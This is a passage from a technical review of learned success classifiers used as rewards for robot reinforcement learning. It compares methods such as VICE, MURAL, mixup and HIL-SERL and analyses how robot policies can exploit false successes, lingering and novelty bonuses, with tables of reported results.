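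| Reward added to the game's own | Minigrid | Montezuma's Revenge | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned success reward | 12.4 | 0.142 | 9.4 |
| Novelty bonus | 55.5 | 0.174 | 19.7 |
| Learned success reward and novelty bonus | 17.3 | 0.176 | 10.4 |
| Cautious success reward and novelty bonus | 57.7 | 0.267 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, false successes removed most of the benefit of the novelty bonus, and the cautious reward restored it. In Crafter, the novelty bonus worked best alone. Li and colleagues' ablation suggests the opposite, since separating novelty from success made MURAL much worse. But their separate success reward came from an ordinary classifier, with no true reward to correct it, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Huang and colleagues accept that rewarding partial success can help exploration, provided the reward underestimates how valuable the partial success is.

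### Novelty that never wears off

CNML's self-correction depends on the policy returning to states that the classifier recognises, and noise in the observations can prevent this. Suppose a flickering screen behind the robot has 1,000 equally likely appearances, and the classifier treats each one as a different state. The robot then needs about eight visits for each appearance, or 8,000 in all, to bring the score down to 0.1, instead of eight. If the noise never repeats, the score stays at 0.5.

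A robot with a camera on its wrist could then get a steady reward by pointing the camera at the screen. This would affect the policy in the same way as a false success, even though the classifier wouldn't be mistaking the screen for a success. A wider distance kernel would treat similar images as repeats, but on raw pixels it might also treat an image as a repeat when a mug had moved. Mixup and label smoothing don't create this incentive because they add no bonus for novelty.

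This is a prediction from the formula. Li and colleagues' robots used simulated coordinates, where a state looks the same each time the robot returns to it.

### When real successes become negatives

VICE and MURAL label the policy's own successes as failures, so the score at a single goal state falls to 0.5 as the policy masters the task. CNML also gives a score of 0.5 to a state the policy has never seen. A policy that has just learned the task therefore scores no higher by staying at the goal than by going to an unseen state.

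The problem is worse when the success examples vary. Suppose MURAL's 150 examples show 150 different successful states, and the policy always reaches the same one of these. The balanced sample contains about seven copies of that state as a success and 1,024 as a failure, so the tabular score is about 0.008. An ideal maximum-likelihood classifier gives 0.007. The policy now gets almost no reward for a correct solution, so it has an incentive to switch to another.

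In practice, a network that treats similar successes alike will spread the negatives among them. VICE has worked on real robots despite this problem. Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that a policy can tolerate missing rewards as long as other successes are still rewarded. Saving the best policy during training is a sensible precaution, because the final one may have moved away from a solution that worked.

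### Lingering instead of finishing

A policy can also exploit a reward without any false success, by hovering to collect positive rewards instead of ending the episode.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and MURAL multiplies them by 0.99 for each step of delay. On the track, a policy that stays at position 0.25 with a frozen CNML score collects 0.1 per step, which is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 if it stays indefinitely. If the episode ends at position 1, finishing earns a single reward of 0.9, so the policy does better by staying at 0.25. If the episode continues after success, staying at the goal is worth 90, which removes the incentive to linger at 0.25.

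*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that even a perfect classifier can reward a robot more for looping than for finishing the task. Suppose the classifier gives a reward of R whenever the robot does what an expert would do, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, an expert who finishes in five steps receives a total of about 4.9R. A robot that loops indefinitely, matching the expert on every other step, receives about 50R.

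The logit has a different bias, which changes during training. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* points out that an untrained policy is easy to tell from an expert, so its logits are mostly negative at first. Ending the episode stops the losses, and the policy may learn to finish early in any way it can. The paper's remedy is to learn a reward for the time after the episode as well. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) writes the value of the final step T as

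r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …

where γ is the discount and s_a is an artificial state that represents having finished. If the finished state earns 0.9 per step, finishing on the track is worth 90 again.

Fu and colleagues offered another solution, maximising the probability of succeeding at least once instead of at every step. When they supplied the success probabilities by hand, a block thrown by a robot arm came within 0.25 of its target, compared with 0.36 under the every-step objective. With VICE's learned classifier, the two objectives gave similar results.

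Succeeding once is a better description of most tasks, but it doesn't protect against an uncertain classifier. The calculation treats each step as a new chance of success. Ten steps at a state with a score of 0.5 give

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.999,

so the policy can appear almost certain to have succeeded by staying at one doubtful state. The chances aren't really independent, because if the state is a failure on the first step it is still a failure on the tenth.

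Ending the episode when the classifier reports success has a similar weakness. *Robometer*'s training recipe does this when the predicted probability exceeds 0.6, and it penalises every step to discourage lingering. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that the probability exceeded this threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. Training with the full recipe raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 percentage points, about as much as training on Robometer's success score alone did.

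## When is it better to collect more failures than to regularise the classifier?

The most direct way to correct a false success is to train the classifier on that failure with the right label. VICE does this automatically after the policy finds the failure. A person can also do it beforehand by steering the robot into likely failures and recording them. These labels are correct, but a classifier that correctly rejects every unfinished state gives no reward until the task is done. Collecting failures therefore works best when the robot has other guidance, usually demonstrations.

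### SERL: fixed classifiers on a real arm

Luo and colleagues tested their SERL software on three tasks with a real robot arm. Two of the tasks used a classifier trained once on collected successes and failures, and the third used a hand-written rule.

| Task | Reward | Training time | Success in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a component into a circuit board | Hand-written rule | 20 minutes | 100% |
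| Route a cable into a clip | Fixed classifier | 31 minutes | 100% |
| Move an object between two bins | Fixed classifier | 105 minutes for two policies | 100% |

SERL also supports VICE, but none of the tasks used it, so the results show that a fixed classifier can be good enough, not whether VICE would have done better. The circuit board task didn't need a classifier because the gripper held the component rigidly, so the gripper's position showed whether the component was in place. In the third task, a second policy carried the object back, so nobody had to reset the scene.

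Each reinforcement learning policy started with 20 demonstrations. Policies that only imitated demonstrations did much worse, even when they had 100 demonstrations. Reinforcement learning succeeded about 10 times as often as imitation on the circuit board, 5 times as often with the cable and 1.7 times as often with the bins.

### HIL-SERL: five minutes of labelled images

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; since published in a journal) extended SERL to harder tasks by letting a person correct the robot during training. The system, HIL-SERL, gets its reward from a classifier made as follows.

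1. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control and presses a button when the task is complete. About five minutes of this gives roughly 200 success images and 1,000 failure images.
2. A ResNet-10, a small image network already trained on ImageNet photographs, turns each image into a list of features. A two-layer network on top turns the features into a success probability.
3. The classifier trains with ordinary cross-entropy for 100 iterations.
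4. If it makes mistakes, the person records more examples of the false positives and false negatives.

The recipe includes neither mixup nor label smoothing. The pretrained features and short training may still regularise the classifier, because its weights have little time to grow.

The classifiers reached 95% to 99% accuracy on evaluation images. The table shows six of the tasks, with a comparison policy that learned by imitation from a similar amount of human help, except on object flipping, where it had 200 demonstrations.

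| Task | Classifier accuracy | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 97% | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Install a solid-state drive | 95% | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 98% | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 99% | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 96% | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 97% | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

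Each of these success rates comes from 100 trials. HIL-SERL also learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, but a person judged each of those attempts, so that result is not evidence about classifiers.

The policies' results are better evidence that the classifiers worked than accuracy figures such as 97%. With 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a classifier that labelled everything "failure" would be right 83% of the time. If 3% of failure images were independently misclassified as successes, a failed attempt of 100 steps would have a 95% chance of containing at least one false success. The true chance was probably much lower, because real errors cluster in similar images and some are missed successes.

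*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) warns that a success classifier with up to 95% precision after offline training can still produce many false positives and false negatives once the robot starts learning.

### What demonstrations and corrections replace

HIL-SERL gives a positive reward only when the classifier detects success. With such a sparse reward, a robot normally has to reach the goal by chance before it has any rewarded steps to learn from. HIL-SERL avoids this by drawing half of every training batch from human demonstrations and corrections, so the policy learns from rewarded steps from the beginning.

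Luo and colleagues tested how much this human help mattered:

| Human help | Insert a memory card | Fit a dashboard panel | Flip an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Good labels were not enough for these tasks. Luo and colleagues did not try a smoother reward in the runs without human help, so we don't know whether mixup or MURAL could have made those runs succeed.

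Human help probably also makes the classifier less likely to err. In the memory-card task, the states the policy visited narrowed to a funnel around the demonstrated and corrected paths. The classifier's training images come from a person steering the same arm through the same task, so a policy that stays close to those paths is less likely to reach states where the classifier has to extrapolate. This may help explain why frozen classifiers worked here but failed on Singh and colleagues' real tasks, where the robot had no demonstrations, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

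Robots may now need fewer demonstrations. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) introduces AutoSERL, which matched HIL-SERL and reached 100% success on insertion tasks from a single demonstration.

### Which failures are worth collecting?

HIL-SERL's 1,000 failure images come from about ten runs of ten seconds each. Many of them are nearly identical, so they cover far fewer kinds of failure than you might expect from 1,000 images. *HACTS* (2025) used the same numbers of images to train a robot to close a bin.

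*PAKT* adds failures that look like success, known as hard negatives. Examples include a memory card that is only partly inserted, sits unevenly or touches the wrong slot. *PAKT* reports that these hard negatives reduced false positives and made the sparse reward considerably more reliable.

The CriticHack experiments by Luo and colleagues help to explain why easy failures are a poor substitute. The overall rate at which successes outscored failures, A, is a weighted average:

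A = λA_wrong + (1 − λ)A_other,

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, and A_wrong and A_other are the figures for wrong-object failures and all other failures. In the drawer task, about 17% of failures involved the wrong drawer. A_wrong was 0.54 and A was 0.85, so A_other must have been about 0.91. Doubling the number of other failures in the test would raise A to 0.88 without making the reward model any better at rejecting the wrong drawer. A test set for a success classifier should therefore report each kind of near miss separately.

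Collecting a failure also requires a person to think of it or happen to see it. If a failure occurs in 1% of attempts, ten recorded attempts will miss it 90% of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it. Reinforcement learning can then make this rare failure common if the classifier scores it highly.

### Near misses can spoil mixup's slope

It might seem best to collect near misses and use mixup as well, but the two can conflict. Take the simplified track again, with successes at position 1 and failures at 0. Now suppose that a person adds near misses at 0.75, so that they make up a share f of the failures. With α = 1 and equal numbers of successes and failures in each batch, averaging the labels of the blends that land at x gives the ideal output:

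p(x) = x / (1 + f/0.75) for x between 0 and 0.75

p(x) = ((1 − f)x + 4f(4x − 3)) / (1 + 3f) for x between 0.75 and 1.

The table compares mixup without near misses and with f = 0.5.

| Position | No near misses | Half the failures are near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Just before 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Just after 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.875 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward now falls as the object passes 0.75, so a policy rewarded with p could settle just before the dip. A real network would partly smooth out the dip, but the near misses would still weaken the slope that mixup is meant to provide.

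If the reward is instead 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the near misses help. At PAKT's threshold of 0.85, a classifier trained without near misses would accept the object from position 0.85 onwards, while one trained with them would accept it only from about 0.96. Hard negatives such as these therefore suit sparse rewards with demonstrations, but a robot that depends on the classifier's slope needs fewer of them.

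Thresholds are common in current systems. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a guide to training a real arm, sets one at 0.8. Raising the threshold removes only false successes that score lower than real ones. It would not have fixed the drawer task, where wrong-drawer failures passed Robometer's threshold more often than successes did.

### Reward models trained on manufactured failures

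Large vision-language models, which take images and text, could remove the need to train a classifier for every task. Their developers also need examples of failure. Because most robot recordings show successes, many developers produce the failures themselves.

*RoboReward* gets more failures by shortening videos and pairing videos with instructions that don't match them. Its training set has about 45,000 examples, each with a progress score from 1 to 5. A clip that ends partway through a task can get an intermediate score, so the labels between success and failure come with real images instead of the blended images that mixup produces.

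Removing only the shortened videos raised the smaller RoboReward model's average error from 0.845 to 1.075, more than a third of the rise from removing both kinds of manufactured failure. With both kinds removed, the training set still included natural failures from one type of robot, and the error on that robot was about the same as with the manufactured failures included. What the model learned from those natural failures did not transfer to the other setups.

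The larger RoboReward model then provided the reward for a real arm, which trained for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks. Success rates are from 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

Training with RoboReward worked far better than no training, but training with a person's judgement worked even better. For a single task, someone willing to label the attempts would have got better results from the same 6,000 steps.

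*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trains a success detector on 52,598 recorded attempts. It too uses shortened videos and videos with mismatched instructions as failures, but gives them half weight because some of the labels may be wrong. For example, a video that stops early might still show the robot completing a simple instruction.

RoboJev also comes closest to label smoothing, because its targets for 10,216 of the attempts are average probabilities from larger models such as GPT-6 Astra. Chen kept only attempts with an average of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, so these targets are only slightly soft. They vary with the larger models' confidence, whereas label smoothing would soften every target equally.

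After training, Chen adjusted the outputs by temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T chosen on separate validation data. T was 0.9, which makes the detector slightly more confident. For example, an output of 0.90 becomes 0.92, ignoring a small offset that RoboJev also allows. Temperature scaling keeps all the scores in the same order, so a false success that scored above a real one still does.

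RoboJev was much less well calibrated in new settings. On a familiar type of robot, its expected calibration error was 0.032 and its accuracy, weighting successes and failures equally, was 95.2%. In laboratories and on robots that were not in its training data, the calibration error rose to 0.148 and the accuracy fell to 78.2%. The original model, without the robot training, had a similar accuracy there, 79.4%. Chen did not test RoboJev as a reward for reinforcement learning.

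RoboReward's main text mentions none of the three methods compared here, and RoboJev's training recipe includes neither mixup nor CNML. Their developers put most of their effort into collecting and creating data.

### Do manufactured failures generalise?

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. About three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. It scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77.

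All five detectors trained specifically to find robot failures did worse than the general models they started from. One of them, Guardian (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), was trained on failures made by altering successful robot movements. It scored 0.85 on one of its own developers' test sets, the highest of all 13 detectors, but averaged only 0.63 overall. Training on manufactured failures may partly teach a detector to recognise how they were made.

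Tasks that depend on small contacts were the hardest. No detector exceeded 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks, where success might depend on whether a peg was fully inserted. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to predict success, and a false success harms reinforcement learning more than a false failure does. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797.

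Newer models are better at this. FailBench's best score on attempts from ArmnetBench, a collection of tests on low-cost robot arms, was 0.78. Chen measured 93.3% for GPT-6 Astra on a different selection from the same collection, using only four images per attempt.

HIL-SERL's small classifiers look strong on the kind of task where FailBench's detectors were weakest. HIL-SERL's timing-belt task and FailBench's assembly tasks both use a standard test board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and HIL-SERL's classifier was 96% accurate. The figures aren't directly comparable, because that classifier had trained on images from the same robot and cameras. But such training is the advantage of collecting data on site, where a person can place a camera with a view of the contact, crop the image around it and record the near misses that matter for that task.

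### Human time, computing and continued learning

Labelling images is a small part of the human effort in HIL-SERL. The person also gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and usually watches the robot for one to two and a half hours, stepping in often at first and less as the policy improves. VICE with mixup needs less attention but more robot time, as REBOOT's long practice runs show. VICE-RAQ, in which a person occasionally answers questions, falls between the two.

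Collecting failures is worthwhile for a single valuable task that someone will supervise anyway, such as an insertion in a factory. It is less worthwhile if the robot has to practise overnight or learn a hundred tasks, and unsuitable if the failures are dangerous or expensive to stage, like dropping a glass.

A small fixed classifier needs very little computing power, since HIL-SERL runs its training on a single consumer graphics card. Meta-NML takes about 20 times as long per state as an ordinary classifier. RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds per attempt on a data-centre processor, which is fast enough to score the attempt once at the end. Scoring all 100 steps of a ten-second attempt one after another would take 26 seconds.

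The main weakness of a fixed classifier is that it can't learn from failures nobody foresaw. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* addresses this with an "ever-correcting" classifier. Whenever a person corrects a false success or a missed one, the label goes into the training data and the classifier is retrained. The corrections take little extra time if the person is already watching.

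With a person's labels, the ideal score at the goal also stays at 1 instead of falling as the policy masters the task, as it does under VICE. But VICE keeps adding negatives overnight, when nobody is there to make corrections.

Regularisation is most useful when a person can show only the finished result. Without demonstrations, the reward has to guide the robot to the goal, and more failures would only make the reward flatter. Mixup or MURAL can give the reward a slope or encourage exploration, and VICE can supply the failures. If demonstrations become available later, the robot will no longer need the slope, so the person can switch to thresholding the classifier's output and add near misses to the failures.
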